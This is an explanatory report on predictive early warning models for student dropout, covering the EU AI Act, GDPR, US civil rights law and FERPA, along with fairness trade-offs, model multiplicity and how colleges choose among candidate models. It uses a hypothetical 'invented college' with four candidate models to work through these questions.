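A college can usually use group membership to test its model, but using it to score students or set their thresholds is much harder to defend in law. Laws in the European Union and the United States set minimum standards for explanation and unequal treatment and, in Europe, for whether a model suits the place where it is used. Almost none of these standards are numerical, so a college has to choose its own measures and justify them.

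### Whether the EU AI Act covers a support model

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 3 of Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: (a) determining admission or assigning people to institutions, (b) evaluating learning outcomes, (c) assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access, and (d) detecting cheating in tests. None of them mentions predicting which students will fail or leave.

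The main argument for covering a support model is that entry (b) includes evaluations whose results "steer the learning process". A score built from a student's marks and used to send them to tutoring arguably does that. However, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) omits the words about steering from its summary of entry (b) and limits the entry to summative evaluation, meaning assessment that leads to a grade or qualification. It leaves out learning analytics platforms that track students' progress for teachers, because these generally don't make final decisions about anybody's education.

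That helps most early warning systems, but other parts of the draft point the other way. Under entry (c), the Commission gives the example of a system that recommends extra reading and writing support for a student with dyslexia. It also includes software that sorts students with special needs into programmes and recommends how much support they get. Under entry (a), it includes systems that assign students to courses within an institution and systems that decide who is eligible for a scholarship. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a web page of examples, has none about dropout. A college therefore has to reason from what its flags lead to:

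| What the score is used for | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to call or email with an offer of help | Not high-risk |
| Filling a limited number of tutoring places | Probably not high-risk, but open to challenge |
| Deciding who must take a remedial course | Probably high-risk, under (a) or (c) |
| Deciding who gets a hardship grant | Probably high-risk, under (a) |

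These positions could change, because the Commission consulted on the draft until July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the opening part of the same set.

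Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it performs only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for a human assessment. An early warning system is very unlikely to qualify. The European Commission doesn't regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of somebody's case as mere preparation. More decisively, the Act bars the exemption for any system that profiles people. Calculating a student's risk score is profiling, because it uses personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about the student.

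Profiling removes the exemption for a system whose use is already on the list, but it does not make an unlisted system high-risk. A support model is therefore subject to all of the high-risk duties if its use is listed and to none of them otherwise.

A vendor can't avoid this classification by having an adviser make the final decision, because it depends on the purpose the provider intends. Splitting the scoring and the list-making into separate products doesn't avoid it either, because the Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system.

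The choice of algorithm might affect whether the Act applies. The Commission's separate guidelines of February 2025 on what counts as an AI system exclude some traditional uses of linear and logistic regression. But they count supervised learning as AI, and a regression trained on past students is supervised learning. A college that prefers a short model should not assume that it falls outside the Act.

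### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk AI systems in education were due to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were behind schedule.

The duties will apply to a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include state universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining a model every summer counts as a significant change. Replacing a logistic regression with boosted trees, or using the scores for a new purpose, would more plausibly count.

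Two rules already apply to every system, whatever its risk class. Institutions must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, although the Omnibus removed any suggestion that staff must reach a particular level. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so a college can't use students' faces on video calls to add a "distress" input to its model.

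### What a high-risk model has to meet

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A college that builds and uses its own model is both. A college that buys a dashboard for tracking engagement and uses its scores to place students in courses can become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Union's new text, the original supplier must then help the college with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

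Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, and must take account of the setting where the deployer will use it. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on transfer. If the invented college supplied a high-risk model to its neighbour, its own records would probably not be enough. The test on the neighbour's finished intakes would be the obvious evidence.

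Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires a system to be appropriately accurate throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. This duty arguably applies to a college that retrains its model each year on students it has already helped.

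Neither article names a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. A provider could comply by calibrating scores for each group or by missing the same share of students who need support in each group, as long as it can explain why that measure suits the support it offers. An overall AUC would be weak evidence of compliance with either article.

Article 13, on transparency, requires a system to be clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The article does not require an interpretable model. Boosted trees with good instructions and tested explanations could comply, while a logistic regression whose output is shown only as a red, yellow or green light might not.

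**Human oversight (Article 14).** The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. An institution like the Ontario college, whose advisers did not feel able to dispute the scores, would struggle to show that they can do this. A log of how often and why advisers overrule flags would be better evidence than a policy that allows them to.

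**Impact assessment (Article 27).** Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, which groups it could harm and how, who oversees it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Many colleges already write a data protection impact assessment, and the Omnibus lets them refer to it rather than repeat it.

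Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A list of SHAP values would not be enough, because it leaves out what staff did with the score. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical use before December 2027.

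A student sent to a compulsory remedial course could easily use the right to an explanation, but a struggling student whom the model missed probably never learns that there was a list. The duties on data and accuracy protect that second student better than the right to an explanation does.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the Act for education, puts the maximum fine for breaching most of these duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

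### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to every early warning system in the EU, including those outside Annex III of the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

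Colleges may not be able to rely on the argument that an adviser makes the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. At the invented college, an adviser exercises judgement about the 300 students on the list, but nobody looks at the student ranked 301st. Leaving that student out might be an automated decision if losing the place counts as a significant effect. The college can reduce the risk by having an adviser read the records of students just below the cut-off, and by letting any student ask for help without being flagged.

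Where Article 22 applies, students can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit scoring company, the Court held that handing over a formula does not meet this requirement. It suggested that telling people how much different data about them would have changed the result could be enough. DiCE produces this kind of counterfactual. Whether or not Article 22 applies, students can request the personal data a college holds about them, which normally includes the score. A college that follows Cohausz's advice not to tell students their exact prediction will therefore normally still have to disclose it to those who ask.

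In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a package separate from the Omnibus on AI, so a college should check the current text before relying on these details.

### Sensitive data and the fairness audit

GDPR Article 9 bans processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies. It does not cover sex, age, family income or first-generation status, so a college can compare students on these under the ordinary rules. Of the four attributes in Opoku and colleagues' study of the Open University, only disability is covered by Article 9. Guessing a student's ethnicity from their surname does not avoid the ban, since the guess is also data about ethnicity.

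The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, an exception that lets providers and deployers process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union made it available at once so that providers could prepare for the duties that start in 2027. It also covers systems outside the high-risk class, with the same safeguards, but doesn't require their providers or deployers to check for bias.

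The safeguards protect students and also make the audit harder:

- The college must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. On a plain reading, a college can't send ethnicity records to its vendor, or combine them with its neighbour's to get enough students in a small group.
- The college must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first. Yet a reliable test of a small group can need several years of students.

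A college can avoid much of the last problem by keeping counts instead of student records. For each group and year, it needs the number of flagged and unflagged students who did and did not complete, and the same counts by score band to check calibration. It can pool these tables across years, and could exchange them with other colleges as long as no cell is small enough to identify someone.

Article 4a offers much less support for putting ethnicity into the live model. If the model needs each student's ethnicity whenever it runs, the college can't easily delete the data after correcting bias, so it would need consent or a specific law. Setting separate thresholds by ethnicity also raises a problem under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers education and generally bans treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin. The directive leaves some room for national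 measures that compensate for disadvantage. It also bans neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, so a college can be liable for a model that never used ethnicity.

### Title VI and unequal effects in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes public schools and nearly all colleges. Other federal laws cover sex, disability and age.

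Disparate-impact liability, which covers neutral practices with unequal effects, comes from the regulations that federal agencies wrote under Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce them, which left enforcement to the agencies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make such cases a low priority and told the attorney general to begin repealing the rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations that December. Its rule did not amend the Education Department's separate regulations, so a college still has to check those. A federal case over unequal effects alone now looks unlikely.

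Suppose a model that doesn't use race misses 40 per cent of struggling Black students and 25 per cent of struggling White ones. A European college would probably have to justify the gap. In the US, a student who sued under Title VI would have to prove that the college intended to discriminate, and showing that it knew about the gap would not be enough on its own. Some state laws protect students more than Title VI does.

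Using race openly in a model is legally riskier. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions under both the Constitution and Title VI. The case did not concern student support, but courts examine any official use of race very strictly. A model that moves scarce places between students because of their race is hard to distinguish from the admissions programs the Court rejected. In February 2025, the Education Department sent institutions a letter saying that the ruling's reasoning applied to support, aid and all other aspects of student life. A federal judge struck down the letter in August on procedural grounds, without settling whether the reasoning extends that far.

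The retreat from disparate impact also weakens a defence for correcting a model by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that an employer could take race-based action to avoid unequal effects only if it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. If courts reason the same way about colleges, a college that faces no liability for a gap couldn't justify separate thresholds as a way to avoid it. Lee and Kizilcec's separate thresholds for minority students and others would be very vulnerable to legal challenge today.

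Yu and colleagues recommended including protected attributes two years before the Harvard ruling. Given how little the attributes changed their models, an American college that did so now would be taking a legal risk for almost no benefit. Replacing race with a proxy is also risky. In a July 2025 memo, which is guidance and not law, the Justice Department warned that neutral criteria, such as geographic targeting, can be unlawful if an institution picks them as proxies for race. A college that uses postal code should record what the code predicts and why the model needs it.

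Measuring error rates by race differs from using race to allocate support places, because it does not affect who gets one. If an audit finds a gap, the safest remedies apply the same rule to every student, such as adding a question about financial difficulty, correcting a faulty input or paying for more places.

### FERPA and student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) limits when US schools and colleges can disclose identifiable student records without consent. It has exceptions for staff with a legitimate educational interest, for contractors under the institution's direct control, and for organisations that carry out certain studies on its behalf, including studies to develop predictive tests or improve instruction. Under the studies exception, the institution must have a written agreement that states the study's purpose and requires the data to be destroyed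 afterwards.

FERPA allows universities to pool student records for a shared model, but the process is slow because each new institution needs another agreement. This helps explain why the universities in Gardner's study exchanged trained models instead of records. FERPA has no special category for ethnicity, so an American college can audit its own model by race more easily than a European one can, but the American college has less legal freedom to act on what it finds.

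FERPA also gives students a limited right to an explanation. They can inspect their education records, which probably include a stored risk score, and the college must respond to reasonable requests to explain those records. The college doesn't have to disclose how the model works, and students can't sue to enforce the right.

### Duties and evidence

| Criterion | Duty | Who bears it | Evidence |
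|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability for staff | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, if high-risk | Provider, then deployer | Clear instructions, a test with planted false reasons, a log of overrides |
| Explainability for students | AI Act, Article 86, if high-risk; GDPR; FERPA on request | The college | A plain account of the score, its main reasons and what staff did with it |
| Fairness | AI Act, Article 10, if high-risk; Race Equality Directive; Title VI | Provider for Article 10, the college for the others | Error rates and calibration by group with intervals, and a reason for each input |
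| Generalisability | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15, if high-risk; no general US federal duty | Provider, with monitoring by the deployer | Results on the target college's own finished intakes, repeated each year |
| All of them | AI Act, Article 27, if high-risk | Public bodies and providers of public services | A written impact assessment |

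## Choosing one model when the criteria disagree

The law sets almost no numerical standards, so a college that has tested its candidates properly may be left with several lawful models, each better than the others at something. It can get from there to one model, or to a decision to use none, in five steps:

1. Score every candidate on every criterion, using the same students, and put an interval around each result.
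2. Drop the dominated models. A model is dominated if another candidate equals or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one.
3. Apply minimum standards, which the college set before it saw any results.
4. Choose among the models that remain by working out what each would mean for students.
5. Record the choice and the reason for it.

### Four candidates

Suppose the invented college and its neighbour want to share a model and have tested four candidates on finished intakes.

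| | AUC at the invented college | AUC at the neighbour | Gap in missed-student rate | Explanation stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, boosted trees | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9 points | 0.70 |
| Q, short logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.78 | 12 points | 0.95 |
| R, Q with group thresholds | 0.81 | 0.78 | 3 points | 0.95 |
| S, small decision tree | 0.80 | 0.75 | 12 points | 0.90 |

The gap is the difference between groups A and B at the invented college. Explanation stability is the average share of a student's listed reasons that stay the same when the analyst retrains the model. Q and R use the same regression, so they have the same AUC and the same explanations. Q applies one threshold to everyone, while R applies a lower one to group A, whose non-completers Q misses more often.

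As before, the gaps at the invented college are uncertain by about ten points either way with one intake, and by four or five with five pooled intakes. To see how this affects the decision, the analyst can draw a random sample of students from the pooled records, with replacement, recalculate the table and repeat this a thousand times. With five intakes, R would have a gap under five points in about 80 per cent of the samples, P in about 4 per cent and Q in almost none. With one intake, R would have a gap under five points in only about 59 per cent and P in 22 per cent, so the college could easily pick the wrong model.

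S drops out first because Q has a higher AUC at both colleges, steadier explanations and the same gap. Q's lead of 0.01 at the invented college could be chance, but that is no reason to prefer S. If S has an advantage that the table leaves out, such as fitting on a sheet of paper that advisers can use without software, the college should add a column for it and keep S in the comparison.

R matches Q in three columns and has a smaller gap, but R, unlike Q, works only if the college uses each student's group when it flags them. Whether a model needs this information is also a criterion, so R doesn't dominate Q, and Q stays on the list until the college knows whether it may use R.

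The two colleges had agreed on an AUC of at least 0.75 at the neighbour and a gap of no more than five points. P fails both standards and Q fails the second. Only R meets both, so step 4 requires no choice. The neighbour would still have to set its own thresholds for R.

### When no candidate passes

If A and B are ethnic groups, R will be very hard to defend legally in the EU or the US. Without R, no candidate passes, and the college has four options.

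It can look for new candidate models. Q's gap comes from applying a single threshold to groups with different base rates, so a better algorithm might not help much. Adding a new input might help, as the question about money trouble did in the mentoring example.

The college can revise its standards, as long as it does so openly. Raising the permitted gap to ten points would not allow either model, because Q's gap is larger than that and P's AUC at the neighbour would still be too low. The college could use Q if it accepted a gap of 12 points, or P if it accepted a gap of nine points and an AUC of 0.72 at the neighbour.

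A college can use a simple rule instead of a model, such as calling every student who failed a course last term. The rule needs the same tests as the models, and it may do badly. In *Predicting Risk Earlier*, Greenstein, Crider-Phillips and colleagues (2023) tested a boosted-tree model that scored first-year students at the University of Oregon before they arrived. Of the 450 students it flagged in the 2021 intake, 64 did not return for their second term. They made up 35 per cent of all the students who did not return. Choosing students with low high school grades would have found 11 per cent, and choosing at random 10 per cent. Simple rules probably do better later in the year, when a college has its own grades to use.

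Finally, the college can do without a model or a rule and spend the money on more advisers, or let students book appointments themselves. It should still measure the gap between groups in who gets help, because students in group A may be less likely to book. If the college measures this gap only for models, the comparison will favour whatever it does already.

### Adding the criteria up

A college choosing between P and Q could give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. *A benchmarking study of responsible machine learning models in educational institutions* similarly combines accuracy, interpretability, stability, scalability and data quality into a single "Educational AI Readiness Index".

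The criteria have different units, so the analyst has to rescale them first, usually by giving the best candidate on each criterion 1 and the worst 0. With only P and Q in the comparison, that gives:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the invented college | 1 | 0 |
| AUC at the neighbour | 0 | 1 |
| Gap in missed-student rate | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation stability | 0 | 1 |

Each model is better on two criteria, so equal weights produce a tie. If the college gives 30 per cent to each of the criteria on which P is better and 20 per cent to each of the others, P scores 0.6 and Q scores 0.4. Swapping the weights reverses the scores. Only the weights affect the result because the rescaling removes the size of every difference. With equal weights, P's lead of 0.03 in AUC counts for as much as Q's lead of 0.25 in stability.

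Adding a candidate that nobody would choose can change which model wins. Suppose the weights are 27 per cent for AUC at the invented college, 25 per cent for the gap and 24 per cent for each of the other two criteria. P beats Q by 0.52 to 0.48. If the analyst then includes S, the worst AUC at the invented college falls to 0.80, so Q's 0.81 earns a quarter of the credit for that criterion instead of none, and Q wins by 0.55 to 0.52. Using fixed scales, such as 0.5 to 1 for AUC, prevents this reversal, but then how much each criterion counts depends heavily on the choice of scale.

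When software uses weights to pick from a set of good models, putting more weight on a criterion may also not improve the result on it. *MESD* (2026) tried several weightings of accuracy, equal flag rates and equal explanations across groups on a German credit dataset. The AUC hardly changed, but the gap in flag rates was about 0.11 under one weighting and 0.02 under another. The gap in explanations was largest when equal explanations received half the weight, although it was tiny under every weighting.

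The college can compare the criteria more easily by converting them into numbers of students. If the scores of completers and non-completers follow bell curves of equal width, then with 300 places P would find about 185 of the invented college's 280 non-completers, and Q about 174. At the neighbouring college, with 150 places and 140 non-completers, P would find about 50 and Q about 61. Each model would find about 235 across the two colleges, so the choice is between P's slightly smaller gap and Q's steadier explanations. Q seems the better choice, because a three-point difference in the gap is within the margin of error even with five intakes, and advisers would notice every year that P's reasons had changed.

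### Equally accurate models

A college looking for new candidates has more to choose from than it might expect. Many models can predict about equally well for the same task while differing in fairness, simplicity or the students they flag, which researchers call model multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines the set of good models, known as the Rashomon set, as

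{h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

Here H is the family of models being considered, L is a model's average error on the records, h* is the model with the lowest error and ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. Listing every model within this tolerance is generally impractical, so analysts search among them for one with the property they want, such as a small gap between groups.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than the one it started with, although finding the least discriminatory model is difficult. As long as a model is less accurate than the best possible one, another model exists with similar accuracy and different predictions. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), other researchers have argued that firms should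 therefore have to search for a less discriminatory model themselves, instead of leaving the search to the people who sue them.

However, a "less discriminatory" model could have a gap of 11 points instead of 12. The invented college needs a gap of five, so the argument gives it a good reason to search but no guarantee of finding a suitable model. A search can also find shorter models, though Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is a reason to check whether a short model has dropped an input that matters for one group.

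Multiplicity also affects how much weight advisers should put on explanations. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everybody, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Accurate explanations of the two models would have given a customer different reasons for the same decision.

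When equally good models disagree about a student, the college's choice of model decides whether that student gets help. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) measures this with "ambiguity", the share of people whose prediction at least one other good model would reverse. A college can get a rough idea of this by retraining its model on many random samples of its records and counting how often each current student makes the list. It can then enter students who make the list about half the time in the lottery for the last places, or ask an adviser to look at their cases.

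Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, show how many versions of one model a university can produce through ordinary modelling decisions. They predicted whether first-year students at a large US public university would enrol again the next autumn, using about 100,000 records and 17 inputs. They trained 6,912 models, one for every combination of options across 11 decisions, such as whether to include transfer students, how to handle missing values and which algorithm to use.

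About 98 per cent of the students re-enrolled, and some versions balanced the training data by discarding most of the re-enrolled students. This lowered the AUC by 0.2 to 0.25 for most versions. It also made the models look much fairer by race, cutting the difference in error rates by 0.3 to 0.6, probably because they now predicted badly for everybody. A college that ranked the models by that gap alone would have chosen some of the worst. The same versions looked less fair by sex.

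Model versions that dropped students with missing values generally had a higher AUC than versions that filled in the values, but the versions that filled in values could be more useful. A college can't drop a current student whose record is incomplete, and these students may need help more than most.

The more versions of a model a college tries, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one did well partly by chance. The college should therefore compare versions on some intakes and test the chosen one on another intake that was not used to choose it.

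### What equal missed-student rates cost

A search may also find no model that is good enough. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, trained a wide range of models to choose 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, who were at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach. Every model found substantially different shares of the at-risk White and non-White people. This fits the argument about multiplicity, because the size of the improvement it predicts is unknown.

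Rodolfa and colleagues then used group thresholds, as R does. They ranked the people in each group by score and filled the list so that it contained the same share of each group's at-risk people. They used one period's results to decide how many places each group should get, then tested that split on the next period's results.

The researchers made this adjustment for four programmes: the outreach in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, an imagined service for school projects seeking donations, and support for students in El Salvador, where between 15 and 29 per cent of students dropped out each year from 2010 to 2016. The model for El Salvador had to pick the 10,000 students at highest risk from about 300,000 in the state of San Salvador, and the researchers compared students well above the usual age for their grade with the rest. Before the adjustment, the disparities in the share of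 at-risk people found ranged from 50 per cent in Kansas to as much as 250 per cent in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced them. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

The researchers found no practical difference between considering fairness when choosing the model and adjusting the most accurate model for fairness afterwards. They also tried picking the best model for each group separately. This worked less well for Hispanic people in Kansas, who made up only 11 per cent of the population, probably because the model that looks best on a small group often does so by chance.

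Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the lists were short. Near the top of a ranking, people who need help are about as common just below the threshold as just above it, so swapping people across it changes little. They expect larger losses when the list is long or when the model predicts much worse for one group. The list in El Salvador covered about 3 per cent of students and the invented college's list covers 30 per cent, so the college can't assume its loss will be as small.

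The college can calculate how much precision it would lose by narrowing the gap. In the earlier example, students near the threshold had risks of about 35 per cent in group A and 45 per cent in group B. At those rates, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 3 means moving about sixteen places from group B to group A. The college would find one or two fewer non-completers, lowering precision by about half a percentage point.

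So R loses little accuracy, but it takes places from the group whose members leave twice as often. A college that most wants to close the completion gap between the groups could reasonably refuse R for that reason, and it should then reconsider whether an equal missed-student rate is the right standard. A college that has bought its model may not be able to get R's results. McConvey and colleagues simulated a vendor's system and found that three of the six adjustment methods they tried changed no predictions for at least one attribute.

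### One model with an adjustable preference

Group thresholds change the list after training. Some researchers have instead tried to build the choice into the model, so that a college could adjust the balance between performance and fairness and get a different model for each setting. Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tried this with the Open University data in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*.

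Their system represents each student by up to 39 records, such as age band, marks on one type of assignment or clicks on the course forum. One component selects 20 of these records, and another uses only those to predict whether the student will pass. Staff can see the selected records, which makes the system partly interpretable. A third component attempts to infer the student's gender, age, home area and previous education from the predictor's internal values. If it succeeds, the prediction still carries information about those attributes.

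The dial is a number from 0, where only good predictions count, to 1, where the only aim is to make the attributes hard to guess. Another network, called a hypernetwork, takes this number and produces parameters for the component that selects the records. In a second version, it also produces parameters for the predictor. Hinkenhuis and colleagues trained both versions with each of four ways of combining the selected records, which gave eight models with a dial.

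Turning the dial from 0 to 1 barely changed the F1 score, which combines how often the predictions are right with how many cases they catch. The score stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 and never changed by more than about 0.004. The gap in error rates between groups widened in six of the eight models, by up to three percentage points, and narrowed in two, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The smallest gap, ten points, came from a model without a dial. In one model, the system selected the student's age band for 63 per cent of students with the dial at 0 and 93 per cent with it at 1, although age was one of the attributes it was supposed to hide.

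Hinkenhuis and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that every setting of the dial produced essentially the same behaviour. They think the signal for good predictions drowned out the fairness signal, or that the signals were too weak by the time they reached the hypernetwork. They used the same learning rate for every component, although guessing a student's gender is much easier than learning to adjust another network's parameters. They also trained all the components at once, so the hypernetwork was learning to control a system that kept changing. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them.

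Three of the eight models in the experiment also ran from only one random starting point, because of maintenance on a supercomputer. The inputs covered the whole course, as in Opoku and colleagues' study of the same data, so an F1 score above 0.9 doesn't show that the system could find struggling students early.

A different design might still produce a setting that lets a college trade one criterion against another. A college that is offered a model with such a setting should run it at both extremes on its own past students and compare the two lists of students it identifies. If the lists contain nearly the same names, the setting has little practical effect.

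### Who sets the standards

All of these methods require somebody to decide how large a gap is acceptable and how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. Technical staff often make such decisions without noticing. Tang and colleagues assigned only four of their 11 decisions to administrators. They assigned data scientists the choice with the largest effect on race gaps, which was whether to discard most of the students who re-enrolled.

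At Oregon, the data team and the student support division agreed on standards in advance, after taking advice from students and from philosophers who study data ethics. They allowed the model to flag some groups more often than others, because a flag led to help. But the share of non-returners it found among first-generation and minority students had to be at least 85 per cent of the share it found among all students. In the 2021 intake, the share it found was 29 per cent higher for first-generation students and 49 per cent higher for minority students than for students overall.

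Greenstein and colleagues' other, weaker standard required the model to do at least 75 per cent as well for less vulnerable groups, unless meeting this would reduce the total number of non-returners it found. They had built the model to find as many non-returners as possible, so this standard could not have ruled it out. They also compared the model with low school grades and a lottery, but didn't report results for a short logistic regression on the same outcome, so the briefing doesn't show whether advisers could have used a simpler model that did as well.

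Students may prefer a way of allocating support that does not depend on any model's predictions. Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski (2023), in *Fairness of Academic Performance Prediction for the Distribution of Support Measures*, asked 1,378 students in Germany to judge a university that predicted performance and could not support everybody. The students thought it fairest to let everyone sign up for support whatever their prediction, next fairest to reserve support for those with poor predictions, and least fair to reserve it for those with good predictions. It made no difference whether an algorithm or university staff made the predictions.

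Letting everyone sign up, the favourite option, doesn't solve the problem of limited places, since a college would still have to turn some students away or make them queue. But its popularity supports keeping some of the 300 places for students who ask for help without being flagged. Students are less useful as judges of whether a model works, since accuracy did not affect the fairness ratings in Lünich and Keller's experiment.

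In *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising*, Klempin, Grant and Ramos report that advisers and other users of predictive tools at nine public colleges were more critical of them than administrators were. A college where managers alone choose the model may therefore overestimate how much its advisers will use it.

Consulting more people may not produce agreement. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without technical training chose among fairness measures and could not agree even on whether to compare groups or individuals. Only one chose equal error rates. In *I think this is fair* (2025), the most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if they belonged to another group. AI experts more often use equal flag rates, which are easier to calculate. Neither study was about student support,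 where people may care more about who gets help.

People can agree on a model without agreeing on how much weight each criterion deserves. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a university that wants high academic standards and its equality committee, which wants more diversity, set different priorities for the same law school admissions model. At the invented college, each party could instead reject any undominated candidates it can't accept. Advisers might reject P because its reasons keep changing, and student representatives might reject Q because of its gap. If R is lawful, everyone can then accept it without deciding how many points of AUC a point of fairness is worth. If no candidate is left, the parties are at least arguing about particular models, and a named manager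 has to settle the disagreement.

### Recording the choice

Many developers describe a finished model in a model card, a short document that covers its purpose, training data, results for different groups and known limits. A standard card concentrates on the chosen model. To defend its choice later, the college also needs to record which models it rejected, which standards it used and when it set them.

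| Entry | What the invented college might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary advising for 300 of 1,000 entrants |
| Candidates | P, Q, R and S, with all four results and their intervals |
| Standards | AUC of at least 0.75 at the neighbour, gap of no more than five points, both agreed before testing |
| Rejected | S: dominated by Q. P: fails both standards. Q: fails on the gap |
| Chosen | R, which passed on the gap in about 80 per cent of samples from five intakes |
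| Known cost | About sixteen places move from group B to group A, and the list finds one or two fewer non-completers |
| Legal basis | Written advice on using group membership to set thresholds |
| Objections | Who preferred another model, and why |
| Review | Every year, and whenever the number of places, the definition of completion or the law changes |

The entry on known drawbacks is the easiest to leave out, because in it the college has to admit that its choice made some students worse off. It is also the most useful entry when a student from group B asks why they didn't get a place, or when a new manager wants to replace R with something more accurate. If the college later revises a standard, it should record the new figure and the reason for the change next to the old figure, so that nobody mistakes a standard chosen to fit the results for one set before the results were known.

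## Adjusting a model bought from a vendor

The invented college could compare P, Q, R and S because it had built them. A college that buys its early warning system usually gets a single finished model and learns little about how it works. Education Next (2021) reported that an estimated 1,400 US institutions had invested in predictive analytics, and that private companies offering little transparency ran most of the models. *Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2026) cites a narrower 2019 estimate that about a third of four-year institutions had contracts with for-profit vendors.

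### What a buyer can see and change

McConvey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of purchase. With a turnkey product, such as Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, the vendor builds the model and the college receives the scores. With an automated platform, such as DataRobot, the college supplies the records and the software chooses the algorithm and prepares the data.

Under a typical turnkey contract, the college controls what happens to a score after it arrives. It can move the threshold, change who gets help, and match the scores to its own records of students' groups and results. The vendor decides which inputs the model uses, which outcome it predicts and whose records it learns from. The college can withhold an input, such as postal code, but it can't predict the effect, because the software may replace the missing value with a typical one or treat the blank as informative.

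A college can calculate every fairness measure described earlier, including missed-student rates and calibration, from students' scores, groups and results, without access to the model. Some colleges may already have most of this data. *EAB risk score reports (Rutgers University)*, a public-records request by Feathers, noted that the university could search its EAB system and compile risk scores by race, gender and subject. The college needs to save each student's score on the day it acts on it. If the software overwrites the September score in December, the college can no longer check whether the September list was any good.

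### Six adjustments to an Ontario college's scores

McConvey and colleagues tested how much a college can improve the fairness of a model it has bought. They couldn't experiment on the Ontario college's live system, so they trained a copy on the college's records, using boosted trees because the college's platform had selected that type of model. They treated the copy as closed, so none of the six adjustment methods could inspect or retrain it. The copy scored students at entry, before they had any college grades, and had an AUC of 0.86 on the 42,138 students held out for testing.

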